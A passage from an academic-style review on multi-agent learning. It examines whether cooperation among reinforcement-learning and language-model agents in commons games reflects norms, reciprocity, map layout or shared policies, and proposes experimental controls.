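A does better to cooperate if $5 + \delta W \le 3/(1-\delta)$, which simplifies to $2\delta^2 + 3\delta - 3 \ge 0$, so $\delta$ must be at least about 0.69. In a fixed pair, $\delta$ only has to be at least 0.5, because the victim itself retaliates in the next round.

In larger communities, the threat to answer defection with defection can lose credibility, because a player that has just met its first defector may prefer to keep cooperating rather than speed up the collapse. Kandori's solution works only if a player loses a great deal by cooperating with a defector, and the required loss becomes implausibly large as the community grows. A single mistake also ends cooperation permanently.

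Ellison added an amnesty. After each round, a random number that everybody sees determines whether all players go back to cooperating. Frequent amnesties make players more willing to punish, because punishing then does less lasting damage, but they also weaken the deterrent. If players are patient enough, some frequency makes them willing to punish and still deters defection, whatever the payoffs. Ellison then showed that patient players can sustain cooperation without the random number, and that his equilibria tolerate small independent mistakes.

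Players that always defect are a more serious problem, since they keep defecting after an amnesty. In the related model of *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), a few agents committed to fixed behaviour are enough to make defection the only equilibrium outcome in some prisoner's dilemmas. *Third person enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) describes a game with a discount factor of 0.75 in which a contagion strategy fails even without such agents. Contagion could therefore explain cooperation among trained agents, but the explanation is fragile.

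Contagion belongs with reciprocity, because each player treats its next partner as the last one treated it. Kandori calls the arrangement a "social norm", with some justification, since all the players react to the same trigger and a player that cheats one member suffers defections from others. However, B defects against C even though C has complied, so B's defection repeats the act that started the trouble and is not a sanction. A shared classification should let agents avoid punishment by complying, and here they cannot.

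### Reputation and the rule behind it

In indirect reciprocity, an agent's treatment of B depends on how B has treated others. C, which has never met B, might spare B's tree only if B has a good reputation. This requires a rule for turning acts into reputations, and the same act can affect an agent's reputation differently under different rules. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, helping earns a good reputation and refusing to help earns a bad one. If C refuses to help B, C's reputation suffers, even if B has stripped every tree in the orchard. Under a rule based on standing, C keeps its good reputation because B deserved the refusal.

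If half the group used one rule and half the other, C could not know whether refusing was safe. A shared rule removes this doubt by defining which conduct is acceptable. Changing the rule would change both what agents do and whom they refuse to help. Indirect reciprocity with a shared rule therefore meets the three conditions for norm-following. Theorists also call such rules norms. For example, *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a well-known paper on the "leading eight" social norms that can sustain cooperation in this way. Kandori's article covers cooperation both with and without such norms, since it also includes players who carry a label that changes systematically with their conduct.

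However, the agents must share the rule, not just each have one. Agents that keep private scores based on what they see may disagree about who is in good standing. The record must also be hard to manipulate. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, proves that when players choose which signals about their past to disclose, those who expect to stay in the community long enough almost never cooperate.

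When researchers give agents a record of each other's contributions, they build in part of the norm. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, each agent sees how much every player has recently cleaned and is penalized mainly for cleaning less than the group's average. The researchers acknowledge that this assumes all agents already have common knowledge of a norm that they should clean. The agents' success therefore shows the effect such a norm can have, but not that the agents developed it.

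### Controls for reciprocity

Hiding identities is the most obvious control. The same Clean Up study did this with 120 people and with 120 trained agents per condition. In one condition, each player had its own colour and everyone's recent cleaning was displayed. In the other, all players looked alike, and people saw only their own record. Both people and agents cleaned much more and earned a higher collective return when they were identifiable. An earlier version, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), reported the same contrast.

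This result does not distinguish reciprocity from a norm. An agent that cannot tell its neighbours apart can neither repay a particular one nor identify one that broke a rule. The anonymous condition also removed the display of contributions, so either change could have caused the drop. The identifiable groups took turns cleaning, which looks like an exchange of favours, but the researchers offer the simpler explanation that an agent in the orchard can learn that apples will soon run short when it sees a cleaner leave the river, whoever the cleaner is.

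Cooperation among unlabelled agents would not rule out reciprocity either. The learners in Weis and colleagues' experiment cooperated without identity labels, and when the researchers told them at the start of each episode whom they were facing, cooperation collapsed into defection. The Clean Up researchers also expect that anonymity would not affect Eccles and colleagues' imitator agents, which respond to how much others clean, not to who they are. In a grid game, an agent can also keep track of a neighbour by watching where it goes. Shuffling the agents' colours every few steps makes this harder without showing a trained network a uniform colour it has never seen.

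A better design hides agents' identities while still showing what they have done. In the berry experiment of Köster and colleagues, for example, enforcers needed to see only the mark on an offender. Researchers could vary identities and marks separately.

| | Offenders carry a mark | No marks |
|---|---|---|
| Identities visible | Reciprocity and norm enforcement can both work | Both can work if agents remember who did what |
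| Identities hidden | Enforcement can work, but agents cannot repay a particular partner once they lose sight of it | Both become difficult, though contagion can survive |

If cooperation holds up when identities are hidden but marks are visible, and breaks down when the marks are removed, direct reciprocity is a poor explanation. Agents could still be retaliating against any marked agent after being harmed themselves.

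Rematching partners every episode prevents an agent from training one particular partner to cooperate, as Foerster and colleagues' learners do, but agents can still reciprocate within an episode. Weis and colleagues' agents needed only 100 rounds to do so with a partner they could not identify in advance. Researchers therefore also have to swap partners during the episode, preferably after every encounter. If agents still spare the trees of newcomers that have had no chance to do them a favour, they are not repaying favours.

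Even this would not rule out contagion, which can work among agents that don't know each other. To detect it, researchers could send in one scripted agent that strips A's tree and then leaves. If A then strips the tree of C, which was not involved, A is passing on bad treatment. An agent enforcing a norm should leave C alone and zap the scripted agent if it comes back.

Removing memory is a more direct test. Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that in Coins and in their version of the video game Pong, agents that see only the current screen cannot sustain cooperation, since the screen does not show what the partner did earlier. But an agent trained without memory may also forget where the apples were, or which agent it had just seen breaking a rule. A more precise test is to train the agent with memory, erase its running memory when a new partner arrives, and compare this with erasing it when the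 partner stays the same. Cooperation that survives does not depend on remembering that partner. It could still come from a norm, because lessons from past punishment stay in the network's weights, or from a habit unrelated to punishment. This control is weaker in Allelopathic Harvest, because a player's colour shows what it recently planted, so the others do not have to remember it.

The last control is to record, for every zap that follows an offence, whether the offence harmed the agent that zapped. If only victims zap, reciprocity is enough to explain the sanctions. Sanctions by bystanders are evidence against direct reciprocity, provided that bystanders zap more often after an offence than when there has been none.

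Separating victims from bystanders requires that some agents be unharmed by the offence. In the orchard, stripping B's tree doesn't harm an agent at the far end if it never feeds there. In Clean Up, a failure to clean harms every player that eats apples, so every sanction against a free-rider comes from a victim. Researchers could instead stage an offence with a single victim and check whether any of the other agents respond. For example, a scripted agent could zap one cleaner without provocation.

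## Could the layout of the environment explain the cooperation?

Suppose each of the five orchard agents starts behind a wall, next to its own tree, and the nearest gap in the wall is too far away to be worth walking to. Each agent then leaves the last apple on its tree, because it alone will eat whatever grows back. The group earns a high return, although no agent has repaid a favour or learned a rule. The effect of the layout is rarely this obvious, but the number of agents, the speed of regrowth, the walls and the starting positions can all produce similar restraint.

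### Is there a dilemma on this map?

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives a test for two-player games. It uses the prisoner's dilemma payoffs $R$ (both cooperate), $P$ (both defect) and $T$ (a lone defector), and adds $S$ for a lone cooperator. The game is a social dilemma if $R > P$, $R > S$, $2R > T + S$, and at least one of $T > R$ (greed) and $P > S$ (fear) holds. The third condition means that mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. The other conditions are the two-player form of Hughes and colleagues' definition.

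The rules of a grid game don't give these payoffs directly, because cooperating takes hundreds of moves. Leibo and colleagues estimated them by training some policies under conditions that made them peaceful and others under conditions that made them aggressive, then pairing the policies in every combination and averaging the rewards. They repeated this for many settings of the same game. Some settings failed the test, and most of those that passed were prisoner's dilemmas.

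For larger groups, researchers use a Schelling diagram. It plots the payoffs from Hughes and colleagues' definition, $c(k)$ for a cooperator and $d(k)$ for a defector, against the number $k$ of other players that cooperate. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) explains that the two curves show the last player's options once the others have chosen. If the defection curve is higher everywhere, that player should defect whatever the others do. This is a dilemma only if everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect, meaning that the right-hand end of the cooperation curve is higher than the left-hand end of the defection curve.

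A small invented commons shows how easily a dilemma can disappear. Each of $n$ agents can either pick one endangered apple now, for a reward of 1, or spare it. A spared apple leads to $g$ apples later in the episode, which the whole group shares equally. If $k$ others spare theirs, an agent gets

$$c(k) = \frac{g(k+1)}{n} \quad \text{for sparing}, \qquad d(k) = 1 + \frac{gk}{n} \quad \text{for picking}.$$

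An agent that picks gains 1 and loses $g/n$, its share of the lost regrowth. The agent therefore does better by picking if $g < n$, but if $g > 1$ the group does better when everyone spares. There is a dilemma only if $g$ lies between 1 and $n$.

| Agents | Apples from a spared apple | All spare | All pick | Only one picks (its payoff) | Only one spares (its payoff) | Dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
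| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5.8 | 1.2 | No |

With five agents and $g = 3$, each agent is tempted to pick its apple. If three of them leave, or if regrowth doubles, a selfish agent does better to spare its apple whatever the others do. With only two agents, there is a dilemma only if $g$ is between 1 and 2. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) uses a game of about this size, in which two agents share a tree of 16 apples on an 8 × 8 grid. In a game this small, a high return is evidence that agents resisted temptation only if the payoffs create a dilemma.

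Some games that look like social dilemmas are not. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, drew Schelling diagrams for three games from the Melting Pot suite. With seven players, Commons Harvest and Clean Up met the conditions for a social dilemma, but Externality Mushrooms did not. In that game, red mushrooms reward only the eater and green ones reward everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a selfish agent gains more in the long run by eating green, even though red seems more tempting. Agents trained in a full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, while agents trained in gradually growing groups learned to eat green ones and earned more. Anyone who compared only the returns could have mistaken this better selfish play for cooperation.

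Researchers can also apply the test to people. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, participants who cleaned more than their group's average collected fewer apples than the others. A Schelling diagram drawn from the participants' play also satisfied Hughes and colleagues' definition.

The result of a Schelling diagram depends on which two kinds of policy it compares, and a third kind might do better than both. The cooperators in the diagram also should not punish. If they zap defectors, defection earns less reward, and a game in which a norm solves a real dilemma can look as if it never contained one. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of fast versions of these games, uses agents trained on a common reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own rewards as defectors. On its open harvest map, a single defector greatly reduced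 the other players' returns.

### Plenty and crowding

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues ran the first experiments to show how much the surroundings matter. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples, and each apple reappears a fixed number of steps after it is eaten. The agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a player for a set time. Hitting a rival earns nothing directly, but the attacker can eat alone while the rival is out. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples came back and how long a player stayed out, and trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting.

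Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or when a hit removed the rival for longer. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were generally more aggressive, since the benefit of removing a rival comes later. But when apples reappeared faster than an agent could collect them, even these agents did not learn to attack. Two agents sharing such an orchard peacefully may therefore seem to follow a rule against violence when they only lack a reason to fight.

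A large supply of apples can protect the last apple in a similar way. If each of five agents takes four steps to reach and eat its next apple, the group eats 1.25 apples per step. In Melting Pot, an empty spot with at least three apples nearby regrows apples at a rate of 0.025 per step, so fifty such spots replace what the group eats (50 × 0.025 = 1.25). If the orchard is large enough that all fifty spots still have at least three apples nearby, the agents never get down to a last apple. Twenty agents eating at the same speed would need 200 such spots, so they might deplete the same orchard.

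Willis and colleagues found that group size had a similar effect in Commons Harvest. They trained agents with separate networks on their own rewards, starting with one agent and adding others one at a time up to seven. With two to four players, collective returns stayed good in all five seeds. With five to seven, returns collapsed because the agents quickly ate all the apples and none could regrow. Their explanation is the same as for the invented commons. The harvester keeps the whole apple but bears only part of the loss from slower regrowth, and that part shrinks as the group grows.

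The larger groups had also trained for longer, which could have contributed to the collapse. But seven agents that had trained only alone also failed to cooperate when Willis and colleagues put them straight into a full group, so crowding is the more likely cause. For the orchard argument, this means that ordinary selfish learning already produces a high return with three or four agents in Commons Harvest.

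Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a version of the orchard with twelve agents. A single hit from a beam removed an agent for 25 steps, with no direct reward or penalty for either side. Over training, the groups went through three phases:

1. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered and harvested badly. Apples stayed plentiful, and the collective return was close to the highest it would ever be.
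2. The agents then learned to harvest quickly and stripped the orchard. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
3. From about episode 1,500, they learned to zap one another, first when apples were scarce and later even when there were more. The return recovered and slightly exceeded its original level.

In the last phase, a group of selfish agents earns a high return, keeps its apples growing and uses its beam often. Perolat and colleagues explain that agents zap rivals to get their apples, and each hit temporarily leaves fewer agents harvesting. This explanation is simpler than assuming that the agents punish overharvesting. If every agent gets hit after 75 steps of play on average and then sits out 25, it misses a quarter of the episode, and twelve agents put about as much pressure on the orchard as nine that are never hit. Groups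 trained without the beam often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

Their Schelling diagrams support this explanation. Early in training, switching one more player from zapping to not zapping lowered the others' returns, as expected if the orchard was overcrowded. By episode 3,000, a player got a higher return by zapping than by not zapping, however many others zapped. But the average return was highest when seven of the players did not zap, so the selfish outcome, in which everyone zaps, was still worse for the group than a mixture.

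### Walls and territories

An agent that can keep others away from a patch has the same incentives as an agent picking alone. In the invented commons, it receives all $g$ apples that come from a spared apple, so it spares it whenever $g > 1$. Perolat and colleagues showed that a single agent on a small map learns to harvest sustainably. They then let only one agent out of twelve use the beam. That agent drove the others out of a territory and kept its apples growing, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map. It collected more apples than the others and moved around less.

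This behaviour resembles a property norm, in which one agent owns a patch and the others respect the boundary, but it doesn't require the agents to agree that entering is an offence. The others might stay away only because the beam keeps removing them, and the owner might zap any agent that comes near its food.

To see how geography affects such exclusion, Perolat and colleagues let all twelve agents use the beam and compared four maps:

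| Map | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Four regions, one entrance each | High inequality, but the first agent to learn exclusion later lost its advantage |
| One entrance each, one region with denser apples | High inequality, and the first agent kept its advantage |
| Extra entrances to each region | No lasting advantage for an early learner |
| No interior walls | No lasting advantage for an early learner |

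The first, third and fourth maps had the same number and arrangement of apples, so the difference between them came from the walls. Perolat and colleagues compared the maps by inequality and did not report which gave the highest collective yield, but they found that sustainable harvesting emerged more readily inside exclusive territories. Such territories could raise or lower the group's total, since an owner may preserve its own patch while crowding the other agents into what remains.

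Agents can also divide up space without walls. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), agents that contribute to a shared resource learn individually to move towards places where it is plentiful. Their contributions make those places richer and attract more contributors, so clusters form. When contributors and free-riders learned at the same rate, removing the preference for rich places made the clusters disappear. Cooperators can therefore cluster without choosing their neighbours or excluding free-riders.

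*Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that some mobility promoted cooperation in most earlier studies with fixed update rules. Changing a map to make walking easier could therefore raise cooperation without giving the agents a norm.

### Starting next to the unpaid work

In Clean Up, a fixed starting position can determine who cleans. Suppose two of five agents always start at the river and the other three start in the orchard, 20 steps away. The two at the river can clean at once, but each of the others would have to walk 40 steps there and back and would miss any apples that ripened in the meantime. After training, the same two agents may clean in every episode while the others wait for apples. Each agent may be doing what is most convenient from where it starts, even though the pattern looks like a rule about whose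 job it is to clean.

Some cleaning is in an agent's own interest. In one recorded run of Willis and colleagues' selfish agents, three of the seven players cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when pollution had stopped the apples from growing. The starting locations were random, so fixed positions cannot explain this. The policies that Willis and colleagues classed as cooperative typically began cleaning at a lower level of pollution. Leaving ripe apples to clean a river that is not yet very dirty is therefore a better sign of restraint in Clean Up than cleaning alone.

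Recent work with language models shows that a division of labour can also develop over repeated play on one map. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had teams of five copies of the same model play versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Each team played five trials on the same map, and the agents kept notes between trials. For nearly every model, fewer agents did most of the cleaning as the trials went on. Some agents wrote that they could rely on others to clean, so by their own account they were free-riding, although an observer who saw only their behaviour could mistake it for specialisation.

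### Controls for the layout

A selfish baseline can rule out the layout only if it has the same map, regrowth and starting positions as the group under study. If the baseline spares as many last apples as the group, the layout and ordinary self-interest are enough to explain the restraint. A simple scripted agent is also useful because its behaviour doesn't depend on how well training went. In their harvest game, Guo and colleagues ran a script that ate apples as soon as it could. All eight models earned more than the script, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did so clearly, and every team ate the last apple before the trial ended.

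Their benchmark also generates new maps and starting positions, so a single favorable layout is less likely to explain every success. But it changes the hidden rules about rewards and regrowth at the same time, and each model played only three sampled configurations. To isolate the layout's effect, researchers have to keep the rules fixed and change one feature of the map, as Perolat and colleagues did with their walls.

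Researchers can put trained agents on an altered map without further learning, to test what those agents have learned, or train new groups on it, to test what behavior the environment tends to produce. Trained agents may fail on the new map just because they are bad at finding their way around it, so each agent should also harvest it alone. If an agent harvests well alone but strips the trees when others are present, it can still handle the map but no longer shows restraint.

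Shuffling the starting positions helps separate the effect of an agent's policy from the effect of its location. In the Clean Up example, researchers could move the two cleaners to the orchard and put two of the others at the river. If whoever starts at the river now cleans, position explains the division of labour. If the original cleaners walk back to the river, their policies have specialised. That specialisation could reflect a norm about roles or a habit left over from training with fixed positions. Training new groups with random starting positions would help to distinguish the two.

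Varying density takes more care, because adding agents changes both group size and the resources available to each agent. Willis and colleagues dealt with this in Clean Up by scaling apple growth and pollution with the number of players. In an orchard, researchers could double the agents on the same map, and separately double both the agents and the trees. If restraint breaks down only in the first case, crowding matters more than group size.

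In games where a zap removes its target, switching off the beam is a poor test of whether sanctions sustain cooperation, because it also leaves more agents harvesting at once. Perolat and colleagues' agents harvested less sustainably without the beam, but either change could explain that. A better comparison would remove agents at random, as often and for as long as the zaps did. If the orchard survives equally well, it benefited from having fewer agents in it, and it did not matter which agents were hit or why.

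### Norms that depend on surroundings

One objection to these controls is that real norms also depend on geography. Perolat and colleagues point out that people have divided shared resources into territories both in real fisheries and in laboratory games similar to theirs. A bay with a narrow mouth may be easier to reserve for one village than open sea, but the villagers can still have a rule about who may fish there. If that rule disappears when the coastline changes, that doesn't show it never existed.

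The objection is correct, and it limits what can be inferred from altering the map, because cooperation that depends on the layout can still come from a norm. Scarcity may be the reason a group develops a rule about taking the last apples, in which case making apples plentiful would remove both the rule and the restraint. A norm can also fail under crowding because agents can no longer see or reach offenders.

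To test whether the layout alone explains the behaviour, researchers have to hold the map fixed and vary what the agents have experienced. They could train several groups on one map with sanctions for picking the last apple, and several others on the same map with equally frequent sanctions for something unrelated. If both sets of groups spare the last apple equally often, the map is probably sufficient. If only the first set does, the map cannot be the whole explanation, though it may have made the restraint possible.

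## Could identical or co-trained policies explain the cooperation?

The five orchard agents might all run the same neural network. If that network leaves the last apple, every agent does, so none risks losing the apple to another. Or each agent might have its own network but have trained with the same four partners throughout, so that its restraint depends on how those partners behave. Teams of language-model agents are a third case, because researchers often build every member on one model. In all three cases, a group can do well in a real dilemma without a rule against taking the last apple.

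### One policy for every agent

When one network controls every agent, researchers speak of parameter sharing. Each agent still sees its own surroundings, so two agents can act differently at the same moment, but any change to the network changes all of them. This matters in the invented commons with five agents, where picking an apple pays 1 and sparing it gives the group 3 to share. If agent $i$ spares its apple with probability $p_i$, its expected payoff is

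$$u_i = (1 - p_i) + \tfrac{3}{5}\,(p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 + p_5).$$

An agent that raises only its own $p_i$ changes its payoff at a rate of $-1 + 3/5 = -0.4$, so it does better by picking. If all five probabilities equal $p$, the payoff is $1 + 2p$, which rises with $p$. This removes the incentive to pick, because no agent can pick while the others spare.

Whether training removes the temptation to pick depends on how it assigns credit. A search that tries whole policies and keeps the one whose copies earn the most together removes it. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the reward of the copy that took it, so the temptation remains and the shared network learns to pick. Parameter sharing therefore explains restraint only when training also scores the group as a whole.

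*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) describes a system with both features, but it uses programs instead of networks. One language model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a Python function that controls every agent. The function can read the full game state and each agent's number, so it can give different agents different jobs. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrites the first model's instructions, feedback and helper code, tests the resulting program, and keeps the changes that improve the score.

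Gallego ran this system twelve times. Eight runs used a ten-player version of Clean Up in which each use of the cleaning beam reduces the agent's reward by 1. The score was the collective return in four runs and the return of the worst-off agent in the other four. The table gives average results for Clean Up, including the penalties for cleaning and zapping.

| Model writing the program | What the search maximised | Collective return per step | Worst-off agent's return per episode |
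|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nothing (hand-designed setup) | 1.93 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Collective return | 3.20 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent's return | 3.16 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nothing (hand-designed setup) | 0.86 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Collective return | 3.12 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent's return | 2.57 | 179 |

The other four runs used four-player Gathering, where the search raised the collective return per step from 2.04 to 2.49 with Gemini and from 0.03 to 2.52 with Sonnet.

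In Clean Up, the programs that maximised collective return made some agents clean all the time. With Gemini, the group earned 3,200 per episode of 1,000 steps, or 320 per agent on average, while the worst-off agent lost 211. When the search maximised the worst-off agent's return instead, the researcher model made the agents share the cleaning in all four runs. In three runs, it used a rota based on the agent's number and the time. In the fourth, all the agents switched between cleaning and eating together, depending on how much waste there was. The researcher model's standing instructions were the same for both objectives and did not mention a rota.

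Gallego calls the cooperation "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality". In an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour, but here the agent that loses 211 could get 0 by standing still, as long as nobody zapped it. It keeps cleaning because the search did not account for what that agent would do in its own interest. Someone watching the rota could easily mistake it for a norm of fair turns.

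Agreement between identical policies is also uninformative, because the first condition for norm-following is that the agents' classifications match, and copies of one function always meet it. A more useful test is to keep nine of the ten copies fixed and train a separate agent among them on its own reward. If this agent learns to skip its turns and earns more, the cooperation depended on all the agents running the same policy. If the other agents' responses make skipping unprofitable, the cooperation could survive among agents trained separately on their own rewards.

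### Agents built on one language model

The teams of five that Guo and colleagues tested also consisted of copies of one model, but each copy had its own reward and notes, so it could gain by leaving the cleaning to others. In the cleaning game, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and returns high, while GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less. Using one model for the whole team therefore does not guarantee cooperation.

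When such a team does cooperate, the cooperation may come from the model's earlier training. All five copies learned from the same texts, which presumably include a great deal about fairness and shared chores, so they may agree about cleaning before they have played together. A copy might also reason that the others will choose as it does, which removes the temptation to free-ride, as the single $p$ does in the commons.

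A classification the agents already have when they start can still be a norm, because the three conditions don't require it to have a particular origin, but it would undermine the claim that the team learned it. Researchers could check how much the agents clean in the first trial, before they have any shared history, mix models within a team, or swap the agents' notes between teams. If an agent given another team's notes behaves as that team did, the behaviour comes from what that team learned and not only from the model.

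### Separate networks that trained together

Mohamed and colleagues give each agent its own networks, and the agents share nothing. This rules out a single shared policy as the explanation for the cooperation, but agents that play together for millions of steps can still adapt to one another's particular behavior.

Suppose that agent A always goes round the orchard clockwise, and B has learned to follow some distance behind. The apples grow back before B reaches each tree, so B never finds a tree with only one apple left. The trees survive and the group's return is high. If a new partner goes round anticlockwise, B keeps arriving at trees that the partner has just picked, and it may strip them. B had left the last apples alone only because of when it reached each tree, and more play with A would not have revealed this.

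Researchers can detect such habits with a cross-play matrix. They train a policy $\pi_i$ in each of $m$ separate runs and record $X_{ij} = J(\pi_i, \pi_j)$, the expected return when $\pi_i$ plays with $\pi_j$. The diagonal entries are self-play returns, and the others are cross-play returns.

Suppose two players replant a small field. They score 1 if they plant the same colour and 0 if they don't. In runs 1 and 2 they settle on red, and in runs 3 and 4 on green.

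| | Run 1 (red) | Run 2 (red) | Run 3 (green) | Run 4 (green) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (red) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 (red) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 (green) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 4 (green) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every run has a perfect score on the diagonal, where it is paired with itself. If both partners come at random from the whole set, their average score is 8/16, or one half. Leaving out the diagonal, so that partners always come from different runs, lowers the average to 4/12, or one third. This second average approaches one half as the number of runs grows.

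The average also depends on how common each convention is. With many runs, if a fraction $q$ of them plants red, the average is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. At 90% red this is 0.82, which looks high even though the green runs fail with nine partners out of ten. Larger groups succeed less often. If five players must all plant the same colour and half the runs plant each, a random group succeeds with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 1/16$.

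Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, turn this pattern into a definition. Two policies belong to the same convention if

$$J(\pi, \pi') \ge \min\big(J(\pi,\pi),\, J(\pi',\pi')\big) - \epsilon,$$

and to different conventions if

$$J(\pi, \pi') \le \min\big(J(\pi,\pi),\, J(\pi',\pi')\big) - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$. In the example, $\epsilon$ can be 0 and $\delta$ can be 1. Two conventions can have equal self-play returns and still be incompatible, so self-play returns cannot reveal how many conventions there are.

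Because players in the orchard have separate rewards, a single return per pairing can hide a newcomer that strips trees and gains what the others lose. Researchers therefore have to record each side's reward and how often each side takes a tree's last apple. High cross-play returns would not establish a norm either, because if the map makes one solution obvious, every run may find it, and partners from different runs will then coordinate without sharing a rule.

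### Recent evidence on unfamiliar partners

Varying the map helps to rule out the layout as an explanation, but it does not prevent agents from forming private habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 2026) studied a foraging game in which two agents are rewarded only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents that had trained in self-play on many arrangements of the goals coped well with new arrangements, but did worse with partners trained from other random seeds. When both the arrangement and the partner were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with a varied pool of partners.

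Zhang and colleagues found similar habits in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. In a ring-shaped kitchen, some agents holding an onion in the bottom left corner tended to go clockwise and others counterclockwise. Either direction works if both cooks use it. The researchers then trained a new agent with six such partners, including copies saved early, midway and late in training. In games with 73 human participants, the new agent earned significantly more than any of the five alternatives. Training with varied partners can therefore make an agent less dependent on particular habits.

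A newcomer can also fail because it is too willing to adapt. In a later version of their paper, Sriraman and colleagues tested agents in a two-player manufacturing task with five possible end products of different value. One existing method scored 44 with partners that stuck to a single convention, but only 3 with partners that could adapt to several, because each agent kept waiting for the other to commit. ConventionPlay trains an agent with both kinds of partner, so that it learns to try for a better convention before accepting the partner's. It scored 45 with the single-convention partners and 54 with the adaptable ones. When conventions differed in value, this approach generally lost up to 5% with inflexible partners and gained 10–50% with adaptable ones.

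In these experiments, both players always received the same reward, so neither could gain by free-riding. The results are good evidence that agents form incompatible conventions, but they do not show whether any agent would treat departing from the convention as an offence.

### Melting Pot's tests with strangers

The Melting Pot suite includes games with conflicting interests and tests agents with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios, and the second version has over 250. Agents can train in a game as much as the researchers like. They then play it, without further learning, alongside a "background population" of bots that took no part in their training. The score is the average return of the agents under test, excluding the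 bots' returns.

The tested agents outnumber the bots in "resident" scenarios and are outnumbered by them in "visitor" scenarios. The first version also had "universalization" scenarios, which expose a reliance on fixed roles by filling every place with copies of one trained policy. In Clean Up, for example, copies of an agent that only eats would soon run out of food.

Agents that scored well in training often did poorly in other scenarios. In two coordination games, agents trained on a shared group reward scored about as well as selfish agents in self-play, but closer to random play with unfamiliar bots. The group-reward agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In a chemistry game, one type of agent did well in self-play and in the other scenarios but badly in universalization, because some of its policies had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

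Melting Pot's scores show that agents can cope with unfamiliar partners, which is different from following a norm. In one Clean Up scenario, three tested agents join four bots that clean regardless of what the others do. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the tested agents should just eat, and that the scenario penalises them for spending time cleaning. An agent that had learned a norm of doing its share would therefore lose points for following it.

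A similar problem arises in Allelopathic Harvest, where four visitors that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green. The visitors can earn well by eating green berries without planting anything. In another scenario, two bots join fourteen residents, who, according to Agapiou and colleagues, should sanction the bots if they plant against the residents' convention. This is close to a test of norm enforcement, but the main score measures only what the residents earn, so researchers would also have to record whom the residents zapped and what those players had done beforehand.

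Later work has used the suite in different ways. *Beyond the high score* (2025) uses the scores from a Melting Pot contest and the demands of each scenario to profile the entries' cooperative abilities. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests its agents in a two-player mining game with three official bots excluded from training. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains and evaluates agents on four Melting Pot games but leaves out the test scenarios, so its results don't show how the agents would behave with strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a contest for language-model agents with the same basic design, in which entrants developed their agents on public scenarios and the organisers then tested them on hidden ones with unfamiliar partners.

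### Norms are local

A group can have a norm and still do badly with outsiders. A British driver who keeps left in France will cause accidents, although both countries have rules of the road and enforce them. If one orchard group punishes taking the last apple and another punishes picking green apples, mixing the two should produce offences, zaps and a lower return. Two groups that have no norms but walk round the orchard in opposite directions would also do badly together. A low cross-play return is therefore expected whether the groups follow norms or have only adapted to their own members' behaviour during training.

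Researchers can distinguish these explanations by replacing one member and watching how the others react. Suppose agent F, from another run, replaces agent E in the orchard group. F will probably differ from E in many ways at once, some of which may break the group's rule while others are merely unfamiliar. Researchers should therefore choose newcomers from many runs, or script them, so that rule-breaking and unfamiliarity vary separately.

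| Newcomer | If the residents have a norm against taking the last apple | If they have only adapted to one another |
|---|---|---|
| Takes last apples but otherwise moves like E | Residents zap it after these offences, including residents it has not harmed | Residents have no particular response to the offence |
| Spares last apples but goes round the other way | Residents may lose some time, but they rarely zap it and still spare last apples | Residents' restraint may break down, because it depended on E's timing |

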